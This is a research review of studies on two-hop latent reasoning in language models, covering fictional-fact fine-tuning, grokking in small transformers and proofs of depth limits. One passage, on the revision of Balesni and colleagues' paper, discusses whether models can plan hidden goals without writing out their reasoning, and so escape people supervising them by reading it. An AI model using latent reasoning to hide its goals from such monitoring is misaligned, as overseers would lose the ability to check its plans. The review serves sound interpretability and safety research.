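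The type of bridge entity may not be the main cause, because the two groups also differ in their second hop. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, while 73% of the year questions ask who won a prize. The earlier LLaMA-2 tests had also found an unusually high success rate for questions about anthems. A country has one anthem, which a model could recall along with the country's other main attributes as soon as it identifies the country. A year has many prizewinners, so the model has to combine the year with a particular prize before it can recall a name. Press and colleagues' results fit this account, since GPT-3 did far better on questions about the internet domain of a person's birthplace than on questions about the literature prize in a person's birth year. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions that lead from countries to less prominent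 facts and from years to very prominent ones.

### A model with known training data

The public documents that Yang and colleagues searched are only a substitute for each model's real training text. For OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, they had the complete text in training order and 557 versions of the model saved during training. They looked for questions whose first and last entities had never appeared together in any training passage. On 110 of these, OLMo had known both facts at some point, and its answers had never looked like guesses.

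The model answered 13 of the 110 chained questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of them, it did so only after learning both facts, as one would expect if it was chaining them. With 557 versions to test, a few correct answers could have occurred by luck, although the screen for guesses also covered every version. The result suggests that a small model can learn to chain some facts from ordinary text but seldom does.

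### Facts about people who don't exist

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of two facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question asks in which city Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts are invented, no text from before the experiment could have linked Russ to Showing, so researchers don't have to search the model's training text for such a link.

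They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people. The chains fell into two groups:

- For 450 chains, the training data included both one-hop questions and the two-hop question, with and without written steps. These were meant to teach the model how to answer two-hop questions.
- For the other 243, the training data included only the one-hop questions. The two-hop questions about these people were the test.

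The 68,580 training examples consisted of 30 wordings of each question, so that the model would learn the facts rather than particular sentences. The two facts in each of the 243 test chains never appeared in the same example. In the test, the open models could choose only among the valid answers. An answer that also named the spouse did not count.

Accuracy alone could miss a weak ability to chain facts, since a model might raise the probability of the right city without ranking it first. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss:

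loss = −ln p(e3 | question)

The loss is lower when the model gives the right city a higher probability. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions and calculated the loss again. If the model has any information about where a particular spouse was born, its loss should be lower on the right answers than on the shuffled ones.

All four models learned the individual facts and answered many two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the steps, but they scored at chance when they didn't. For the open models, the loss on correct answers stayed almost the same as the loss on shuffled answers throughout training. The models had seen 450 worked examples of direct answers in the right format, but still seemed to have no information about the cities in the test.

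### Facts learned together

Balesni and colleagues then made the task easier. In one version, the training text always gave the two facts of a chain together, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama 3 8B now answered some test questions correctly without written steps. Extra details about Russ and Hay between the facts made little difference. Adding the facts of three other couples lowered the accuracy, and adding those of ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

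The paper counted this as latent reasoning, but the model may have learned a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues themselves point out that training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing" when "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same text. The model could also learn to name any city from the text that mentioned Russ. In the version with three other couples, such a guess would be right one time in four, so accuracy above zero doesn't show that the model used Hay to find the city.

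In another version, the model was not fine-tuned, and its prompt contained the facts, mixed with those of ten other couples. Llama 3 8B again answered some questions correctly. Here the model doesn't need to recall anything from its weights, and attention can link the two sentences. But *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting statements.

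### Trying to force the chain

The models may fail because they store the second fact in too early a layer, the explanation that *Hopping Too Late* proposes. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues argue that accuracy should then be around 50%, far above what they found.

They also tested directly whether storing the facts in order across layers helps, by training Llama 3 8B in stages. They trained it on the first facts in layers 0 to 12, with the other layers frozen, then on the second facts in layers 12 to 24, and finally on the two-hop examples with all layers trainable. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Storing the facts in the right order was not enough, though this evidence is weaker because training in stages also made the model worse at one-hop questions.

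In a further test, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it. One version used the logit lens and rewarded the model for predicting the spouse's name from the vector at layer 10. The other rewarded it for making the vector resemble the model's input embedding of the name, the vector the network starts from when it reads the word. The model learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop training examples but not for those in the test, and its answers didn't improve.

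Balesni and colleagues proposed that the problem arises because the bridge entity has two roles in training. "Hay" is an output when the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, but an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. Training gives the model no reason to represent Hay the same way in both cases, so the result of the first hop may be useless as the starting point for the second. A chain of thought solves this because the model outputs "Hay" and then takes it as input.

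### What the revision changed

The first version called the failure a "curse", by analogy with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that "B is A". It suggested that language models might lack any general ability to chain facts internally, and that this could be a fundamental limit. It also concluded that if models can plan only in writing, people can supervise them by reading what they write, and hidden goals are less of a danger.

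As further support, Balesni and colleagues tested nine commercial and open models on the real-world questions from *Hopping Too Late*. Without written steps, the models scored 0% on more than half of the question categories. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many categories must have had only a few questions left. Balesni and colleagues sampled 1,500 questions for each model, spread over dozens of categories, and then dropped those for which the model didn't know both facts. A model that answers one question in ten correctly will often get all the questions wrong in a category of five.

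The 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, added one experiment that overturned the general claim. Llama 3 8B again learned facts about fictional people, but each fact now linked the person to something real. For example, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The two-hop question was about a property of her favourite language, such as its creator or release year.

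There were 17 sets of about 20 such facts. After fine-tuning, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps, and its loss was clearly lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. Since the shuffled answers include popular names as often as the correct ones do, guessing from frequency can't explain the lower loss. No text had linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, so a stored association can't explain it either. A few questions may have been easier than intended, because one set gives people's countries of birth and "Virtanen" is a common Finnish surname, but the surname wouldn't help with questions about programming languages.

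The revision withdraws the claim that models completely fail to combine separately learned facts and concludes that language models can chain facts internally. It no longer suggests that the failure makes hidden goals less likely, and it warns that two-hop trivia may be a poor guide to the reasoning that matters for safety. The real-world tests now cover 19 models and have moved to an appendix. The revision keeps the failure with two fictional facts, the unsuccessful attempts to fix it, and the proposed explanation.

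The revision also says that both successes and failures in this research can mislead, because success on real facts may come from memorised associations and failure on invented facts may come from the artificial way the model learned them.

### Whether fine-tuned facts are like other facts

That second possibility was the main objection to the original experiment. In ordinary training data, a well-known entity appears in many sentences, as the subject of some facts and the object of others. In the fictional data, Hay appears in two facts and at most one two-hop question. The names may have made this worse. Balesni and colleagues wanted names that are a single token in Llama 3 and ended up with ordinary English words, so the model had to treat "Hay" as a person and "Showing" as a city.

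In the first version, Balesni and colleagues replied that the models had really learned the facts from the 30 wordings, since they could use them in a chain of thought. They added that the reversal curse affects facts from both kinds of training, which suggests that models store them in similar ways. But success with a chain of thought shows only that a model can write "Hay" and then use the word after reading it, and by their own explanation, the problem doesn't arise in that case.

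The new experiment answers part of the objection by showing that a fine-tuned fact can serve as the first hop. The idea came from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024). *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* showed that a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They attribute this to structures the model learns in pretraining and can then apply to new facts.

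The revision describes the contrast with two fictional facts as surprising and leaves it unexplained. The new experiment made both the second fact and the bridge entity real, so the failure with Russ and Hay could come from a second fact that the model can't use in a chain, or from a bridge entity it has learned little about. Chaining a real first fact with an invented second one, such as a made-up fact about Scala, would help distinguish these explanations. Feng and colleagues report that fine-tuning can store facts in both early and late layers and that facts generalise differently depending on the layers, so the answer may depend on where the model stores the new fact.

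Small models trained from scratch, whose facts all come from the same kind of training, also fail on some chains. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model has seen a chain's second fact only in isolation, its upper layers learn to turn the bridge entity into an answer but not to do so within a chain. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models can complete such chains if the training data also includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds signs that a transformer must learn each fact twice to chain facts internally. These results all fit the idea that a model can represent the same entity in two incompatible ways.

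### Testing the mismatch

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model that a person is a citizen of Japan, and the model must then name the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts and knew 86 to 91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. On 213 such questions, they scored about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 51 to 54% on the same chains before the facts were changed. Unlike in many MQuAKE questions, the newly taught word is never the answer, so a model can't succeed just by repeating it.

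Shi then took the model's vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" and compared it with the model's vectors for the new and old countries, taken from sentences such as "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning, the phrase's vector was closer to the new country in only 38% of questions, measured at the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge entity. The models had learned to output "Japan", but they often still represented the old country in the middle of a chain.

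Replacing that vector with the one for the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and much of the failure came from the vector it received. This is close to the swap missing from the early repair experiments, because the inserted vector represents a different entity and the answer changes to match.

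Shi used this to design a better way to teach facts, called LEGIBLE. It adds a term to the training loss:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the person's country, and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" at the same layer. Training makes h more like e, and another term keeps the vectors for other people's countries unchanged. The training data contained no two-hop questions, but accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than the models' accuracy on their original facts.

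Shi also reran Balesni and colleagues' test with fictional people and real bridge entities, using 18 sets of facts. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Second fact alone, with the real entity named | 67 | 66 |
| Two-hop question after ordinary fine-tuning | 17 | 11 |
| With the input-embedding reward | 17 | 11 |
| With the logit-lens reward | 22 | 20 |
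| With LEGIBLE | 49 | 41 |

This supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation and suggests why their attempted fixes failed. They trained the bridge vector to resemble the word's input or output vector, but the second hop needs the vector that the middle layers produce after the model reads the word. However, the method works only if the model already knows the bridge entity. It has no such vector for Hay, only one for dried grass, so these results don't explain why models fail with two fictional facts.

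Facts from ordinary training seem to have a milder form of the same problem. Shi took chains for which Qwen2.5 7B already knew both facts and retrained the model on the first fact. Accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 75% to 89% with LEGIBLE, but fell to 57% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same text.

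## 2024–2026: What small transformers learn when trained on chained facts

The experiments with fictional people controlled only the last stage of training. Llama 3 8B had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it learned about Russ and Hay, and the researchers couldn't know which facts that text had chained together. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on only invented facts. These researchers know everything in the training data, so a right answer to a new chained question can't come from a document they overlooked. They can also leave out one fact or one chain and retrain the model to see whether it made a difference.

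### Four kinds of test question

Suppose the training data for a model states six facts about a man called Ben:

- Ann's boss is Ben.
- Gus's brother is Ben.
- Dan's tutor is Ben.
- Ben's neighbour is Cara.
- Ben's landlord is Finn.
- Ben's doctor is Eve.

It also contains two chained questions with their answers: Ann's boss's landlord is Finn, and Gus's brother's neighbour is Cara. Four of the six facts therefore occur in a training chain, and the facts about Dan's tutor and Ben's doctor occur only alone. Here, the first four are "chained facts" and the other two are "lone facts". The model can then face four kinds of new question:

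| Test question | First fact | Second fact | Right answer | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's boss's neighbour | Chained | Chained | Cara | II |
| Dan's tutor's neighbour | Lone | Chained | Cara | OI |
| Ann's boss's doctor | Chained | Lone | Eve | IO |
| Dan's tutor's doctor | Lone | Lone | Eve | OO |

In the labels, I stands for in-distribution and O for out-of-distribution, so the questions about the doctor have an out-of-distribution second hop. A person who knew the six facts could answer all four questions, and a model that has learned a general rule for composing facts should be able to as well.

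### A late change from memorising to chaining

Most of this research uses a design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). They generated 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random links to other entities, drawn from 200 relations. They set aside 5% of the resulting 40,000 atomic facts as lone facts. Each entity and relation is a single token with no inherent meaning. A chained question therefore has three tokens, as in "Ann, boss, neighbour", and the model has to predict the fourth.

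In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer version of GPT-2 on all the atomic facts and on about 273,600 chained questions, roughly 38% of those that the chained facts allow. After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new questions that combined two chained facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Training normally ends around this point because the model already fits its training data. Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as many steps, more than a thousand passes through the same data, and accuracy on the new questions rose until it was almost perfect.

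Researchers call this late jump grokking and had first observed it on small algorithmic tasks. Even after 2 million steps, the model still scored zero on questions that combined two facts it had seen in training only on their own, never as part of a chained question.

How quickly the model generalised depended on the mix of its training data:

φ = chained questions in training / chained atomic facts

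In the main experiment φ was 7.2. Every chain has exactly one second fact, so φ is also the average number of training chains in which a chained fact comes second. The model generalised sooner when φ was higher. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, although that data included about 95% of all possible chains. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed made no such difference. This was surprising because, under earlier explanations of grokking, a model needs a critical amount of data. Larger models needed fewer steps and two-token names slowed learning, but neither changed the overall pattern.

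### One fact stored in two places

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching that replaces vectors with ones from slightly different questions.

After grokking, the model handled "Ann, boss, neighbour" in two stages. By layer 5, the vector at "boss" encoded Ann's boss, Ben, while the vector at "neighbour" still encoded only the relation. The upper layers then combined the two to produce Ben's neighbour, Cara.

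The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 even at the start, when the model had only memorised its training questions. Replacing the vector hardly affected the answer then, but the effect became much larger during grokking. The model already represented the bridge entity and gradually learned to use it.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by the number of items each method has to store. To memorise everything in the main experiment, the model must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 chained answers. To chain facts, it must store the 40,000 facts in its lower layers for the first hop, and up to 38,000 of them again in its upper layers for the second. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights and so favours the solution that stores less. If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should speed up the change, and in a further experiment it did.

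It also explains why the model fails on lone facts. To answer "Ann's boss's doctor", where Ann's boss is Ben, the model needs the fact about Ben's doctor in its upper layers, but no training question requires it there. Layer 5 encoded the right bridge entity for lone facts too, so the first hop wasn't the problem. This makes the "hopping too late" hypothesis more specific. Whether a second hop comes too late depends on whether training has put that fact into the upper layers, which it does for only some facts.

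A second task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Here it also succeeded on facts it had only seen alone, which shows that a transformer can use such facts when it doesn't have to look them up in sequence.

### The second fact has to appear second

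Wang and colleagues tested only questions that combined two chained facts or two lone ones, so their results don't show directly which lone fact causes the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same data and model but tested all four combinations of chained and lone facts. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new questions made of two chained facts, and much later learned to answer questions with a lone first fact and a chained second one. It never learned to answer questions with a lone second fact.

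A model can also be trained on chains that contain a fact and still be unable to use that fact as a second hop. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in every training chain but kept them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, even when the training data also stated them alone, and did as well as before on everything else. They also found that the more often a fact came second in the training data, the earlier in training the model could use it that way in new questions. This probably explains much of the effect of φ, which measures the same kind of exposure.

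The model had no general difficulty with the entities involved. Each entity was the bridge in about 137 training chains on average, so a model that fails on Ben's doctor has still trained on many chains that pass through Ben. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the lone facts involve a separate set of 500 entities that appear in no training chain.

Training on facts in chains mattered more than training on them individually. A model trained only on chained questions, with no atomic facts, still learned to answer new chains, although it took longer. With three hops, Ye and colleagues again found that a fact the model had seen only on its own worked only in the first position. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that longer chains require far more data and more layers.

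### Why a lone fact works as a first hop

Token order is part of the reason. Since later tokens can't affect earlier positions, the vector at "tutor" is the same in "Dan, tutor" and in "Dan, tutor, neighbour". When the model learns who Dan's tutor is, it also learns the first hop of every question that begins with "Dan, tutor". The second hop isn't learned this way, because the name "Ben" never appears in the chained question.

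But the upper layers also have to recognise that vector as Ben. Ye and colleagues measured how similar the layer-5 vectors for one bridge entity were across different questions. At first, the vectors for Ben would have been scattered. Those from chained facts then clustered together as the model learned to combine such facts. The vectors from lone facts joined the cluster later, just as the model began to use lone facts as first hops. This happened when 80% of the atomic facts were chained, but not when 50% or 30% were.

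Ye and colleagues call the success with lone first facts "illusory", because it depends on this shared prefix and on the example set by the chained facts. That seems too harsh, since the model still finds the right bridge entity and uses it to answer a question it could not have memorised. Their experiments do show that this success needs favourable training data.

They also inserted the vector for one question's bridge entity into another question with a different bridge entity and second relation. If the vector for Ben goes into a question that asks for someone else's neighbour, a model that chains facts should answer Cara, Ben's neighbour. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. It almost never worked while the model was still memorising.

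At that early stage, however, the logit lens already recovered the right bridge entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases where the first fact was a chained one. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the atomic statements of the chained facts from training but kept the chains. Early on, the model could name some of the bridge entities when asked directly, but it lost this ability as its answers to new chained questions improved. It apparently still used the bridge entities, but in a form it could no longer give as an answer.

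### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at why a model can't use a fact as the second hop if that fact appeared only on its own in training. They trained an 8-layer model on the usual mix of facts for 3.5 million steps. On new two-hop chains, its accuracy was perfect when both facts had appeared in training chains, over 80% when only the second had, and almost zero whenever the second had not.

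Using the logit lens, they placed the transition between the two hops at layer 5. By that layer, the bridge entity was clearly readable at the first relation, and from layer 6 the answer began to emerge at the second relation. They therefore treated the layer-5 vector at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge entity.

They then tested whether the model represented an entity the same way whichever first hop led to it. In "Ann's boss's landlord", for example, they replaced the vector for "Ann's boss" with the one for "Gus's brother". Both stand for Ben, so the answer should still be Finn. To make sure the answer wasn't already stored at the position of "landlord", they also replaced the vector there with one from a question with a different answer. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after these replacements. Vectors from chained facts began to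 work as the model learned to combine chained facts, and those from lone facts did so later, as it learned to use lone facts as first hops. Inserting random noise instead reduced accuracy, so the model was using the vector.

This confirms that the first hop works and the problem is in the second. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the model learns that Ben's doctor is Eve, the name "Ben" is in the question, so the lower layers can find Eve by themselves and the upper layers only need to pass Eve on to the output. In "Ann's boss's doctor", the upper layers instead receive Ben and "doctor" at separate positions and have to look up Eve themselves, which learning the fact alone doesn't train them to do.

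Three experiments support the explanation:

- A single matrix multiplication could predict the model's final vector almost perfectly from its layer-5 vector when the question asked for one fact. The upper layers were therefore doing little more than changing the answer's format. The prediction was much worse for chained questions. That half of the result is less informative, because the matrix saw only the vector at the second relation, and the bridge entity is at the first.
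- Blocking attention from the relation to "Ben" in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts. Blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers reduced accuracy on chained questions to nearly zero.
- Retraining only layers 6 to 8 on the lone facts greatly improved accuracy on both kinds of question with a lone second fact. Instead of the words "Ben" and "doctor", these layers received the layer-5 vectors that stand for them in a chain. The retraining took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training.

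The retraining is the strongest evidence because it repairs the failure without showing the model any chain that contains a lone fact. It also shows that the original skill was limited, since the upper layers had learned to look up only particular facts from internal vectors and needed separate training to look up each additional fact this way.

Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder version, feeding the ordinary input vectors for all the atomic facts directly into layer 5. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chained-then-lone questions but fell to about 6% on lone-then-chained questions. Their preferred remedy is to make the upper and lower layers share weights.

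Storage in the right layers may not be the only obstacle. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues started with models that share weights between layers and had already learned to chain facts, including facts they had seen only on their own. They then taught these models 2,000 new facts, each stated only on its own. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second, even when they had found the right bridge entity. A missing second copy of the fact can hardly explain this failure, because these models reuse their layers. They probably couldn't look up the new fact from the internal vector for the bridge entity.

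### Right answers by another route

Researchers who fully control the training data can rule out memorised answers to new questions, but the model still may not chain facts in two steps. In one experiment, He and colleagues added training chains in which each lone fact came second, but none in which it came first. Accuracy on new questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the right bridge entity wasn't readable in the middle layers. That alone would be weak evidence against two-step chaining, since a model can use a bridge entity in an unreadable form. But when these models learned new facts, they couldn't chain them with old ones at all, which suggests that they hadn't learned a reusable two-step method.

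*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* studies models trained only on atomic facts and examples that map each bridge entity to itself, with no chained questions. The models still answer chained questions almost perfectly when the data has only one kind of first relation. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model can compose facts after training with such examples, but not without them.

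However, a single-layer network that only adds up the contributions of the tokens in the question can do the same, even though it has no second step in which to look anything up. Training links Ann directly to Cara, because Ann leads to Ben and Ben leads to Cara. As the number of first relations rises to nine, each starting entity leads to more possible answers, and accuracy falls. The larger transformers in the study, including some with modern designs, show the same decline, so they may rely on the same kind of link. A right answer to a question with an out-of-distribution second hop therefore doesn't prove that a model performed two look-ups either.

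### How far the small models resemble pretrained ones

Pretrained models also seem to retrieve the same fact from different places depending on its role. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the 28-layer GPT-J relies mainly on shallow feed-forward layers when a question names the subject, but on deeper ones, around layers 17 to 21, when the same fact is a second hop. After an edit to shallow layers that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, GPT-J outputs the new capital when asked about Spain, but still outputs "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. One would expect this if the model had two copies of the fact and the edit changed only one.

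The experiments with fictional people fit the pattern too. Llama 3 8B failed to chain two invented facts, which matches the case where both facts appear in training only on their own. It had some success when the second fact was real, such as who created Scala. Many texts mention Scala's creator without naming the language, so that fact may well have appeared as a second hop in the model's original training. If so, the model should fail to chain a real first fact with an invented second one, but this combination has not been tested.

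The need for exposure also supports Yang and colleagues' guess about why models chain facts through countries better than through years. If they are right, a pretrained model should be able to chain some facts but not others, depending on how its training text used them.

Unlike the artificial data, ordinary text contains many passages that repeat or copy a name, so a pretrained model has learned to link a name it outputs with the same name in its input. Word order also differs. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model reads "spouse" before it reaches the song, so its vector at "Imagine" differs from its vector there in a question about the performer alone. The automatic head start for first hops may therefore be weaker in English than in the artificial data.

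Real collections of facts also seem to contain too few chains for grokking. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, calculated a φ of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultihopQA, while small models need at least about 3.6. They raised φ by adding generated facts, some of them false, and a small GPT-2 then answered almost 100% of the comparison questions correctly. Those questions have no hidden middle entity, so the result is weak evidence about chaining. The low φ is also from only one benchmark. Text across the whole web may use a well-known fact in many more chains, as Ye and colleagues suppose, but nobody has measured this. Ye and colleagues describe their own findings as preliminary guidance for understanding large models.

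Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on their artificial data. It went through the same stages, although its accuracy with lone first facts fluctuated widely.

Pretraining on ordinary text may also teach much less about chaining than the artificial data does. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The test gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's year. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. No other model reliably beat guessing. All the facts were in the prompt, so storing a fact in the wrong layers can't explain the failures. Allen-Zhu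 expects that larger models may learn the skill, and recommends putting simple two-hop examples into the training data from an early stage.

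## 2024–2026: How much data, depth and capacity composition requires

A transformer may fail to chain facts because its architecture makes this impossible or because it didn't learn to during training. Theorists have studied the first possibility by calculating how many layers a chain requires and how wide they must be, while experimenters have studied the second by varying the training data and model size.

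### What a single layer cannot do

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that one transformer layer can't reliably compose two functions if the functions are large enough. In their set-up the prompt lists all the facts. It gives the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Let H be the number of attention heads in the layer, each of which gathers information from other tokens separately. Let d be the length of the vector a head produces and p the number of bits per entry. The layer must sometimes answer wrongly if

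H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof treats the layer as a conversation. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she has to describe her entire list. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message. Xavier can't tell which list is right, so he will sometimes be wrong if Helen's profession differs between them.

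An attention head has the same problem. Its output at John's token is a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt. All the sentences about professions together contribute only d numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits, however long the list is.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads with 64 numbers each. Counting one extra number per head, at 16 bits per number, a layer can pass on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, which is too few once the list has more than about 1,220 people. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions. This minimum is 14% for 2,000 people and never exceeds a third.

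This doesn't prevent a deep model from answering ordinary two-hop questions. Peng and colleagues suspect that models with more layers have the same weakness, but they acknowledge that their proof doesn't work for those models. The proof also assumes that the facts are in the prompt. If a model has stored the professions in its weights, Xavier already has Faye's list and needs only the name "Helen".

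Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem's argument also applies to a one-hop question, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the last token of the prompt. Full-sized models answer such questions easily. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) extends the limit on composition to calculations with unlimited precision, but still only for a single layer.

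### Adding layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Their task is to compose L functions listed in the prompt, where most steps also need an extra input that comes at the very end. A transformer with L layers can't do this if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, even a very small transformer can. Much of the difficulty comes from the reading order. The function needed last comes first in the prompt, and its tokens can't see anything that follows. If every token could see every other, about log L layers would be enough.

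The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a model with the dimensions above, the theorem guarantees failure only when the prompt has more than about 10^1,047 tokens. The theorem matters because it proves that an extra layer can exponentially reduce the size a model needs. Chen and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can complete the task with a chain of thought of L steps, so written steps can replace the missing depth.

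Other designs have similar limits. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) uses the same task to prove that exponentially many layers of linear attention, a variant that takes less compute, can't make up for too few layers of full attention. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a trade-off between depth and memory for state-space models, which process text using a fixed-size memory.

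The number of layers a transformer needs can grow more slowly than the number of hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a transformer that follows k links within a prompt using only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is three layers for two hops and five for eight. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a similar construction for chains of functions, some of them stored in the weights. One layer computes where each single step leads, the next joins these into two-step jumps, and the one after that joins those into four-step jumps. The model must be wide, because it has to represent where a jump leads from every possible starting point. For four hops among 500 people, the construction needs vectors with 10,000 entries, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-2.

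### The price of another hop

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Yao and colleagues measured what training achieves for chains of two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people in five levels and linked each person to people in the next level through 20 relations, such as "instructor". They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on all the single facts and a sample of chained questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" A model passed if it answered more than 80% of new questions correctly.

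| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Needed with a curriculum | – | 40,000 | 100,000 |

With enough training questions, the models answered nearly all new ones correctly at every chain length, but each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. With 250 people and 10 relations, that number rose more slowly, from 4,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits these results, although three chain lengths and a few training set sizes can't establish its exact shape. Models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the smallest one, and so did a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text.

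Yao and colleagues trace the extra training data that longer chains need to the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. With 20,000 training questions, the model scored 99.9% on two hops and 2% on four. The small models of the previous section could use a fact as a second hop only after seeing it in that position, but a lack of such exposure doesn't explain this gap. Each fact appeared about ten times in each position it could occupy, whether the chains had two hops or four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains too.

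A curriculum greatly reduced the number of training questions needed. Training began with two-hop questions and added three-hop and four-hop ones in later stages. The last row of the table includes only questions of the full length. Counting the shorter ones too, the four-hop model trained on 232,000 questions, about a ninth of the original two million. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only a little, so the order mattered. The model apparently built the look-up for each hop on top of those it had already learned.

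Longer chains also required more layers. In a preliminary test on the smaller dataset, three layers were enough for 96% accuracy on two hops, four layers for 100% on three hops, and five layers for 95% on four hops. With one layer fewer, accuracy fell to 31%, 55% and 83%, respectively. The trained 12-layer model looked up the entities of a four-hop chain one after another in successive layers, which would explain this pattern.

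Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where d is now the width of the whole model. This formula can't explain their measurements. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only when a chain has more than a million hops. The proof also assumes that the model's attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. The experiments are better evidence that depth matters at realistic sizes, though they cover too few hops to rule out slower growth. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for logical deduction, where more layers closed the gap to written reasoning and more attention heads did not.

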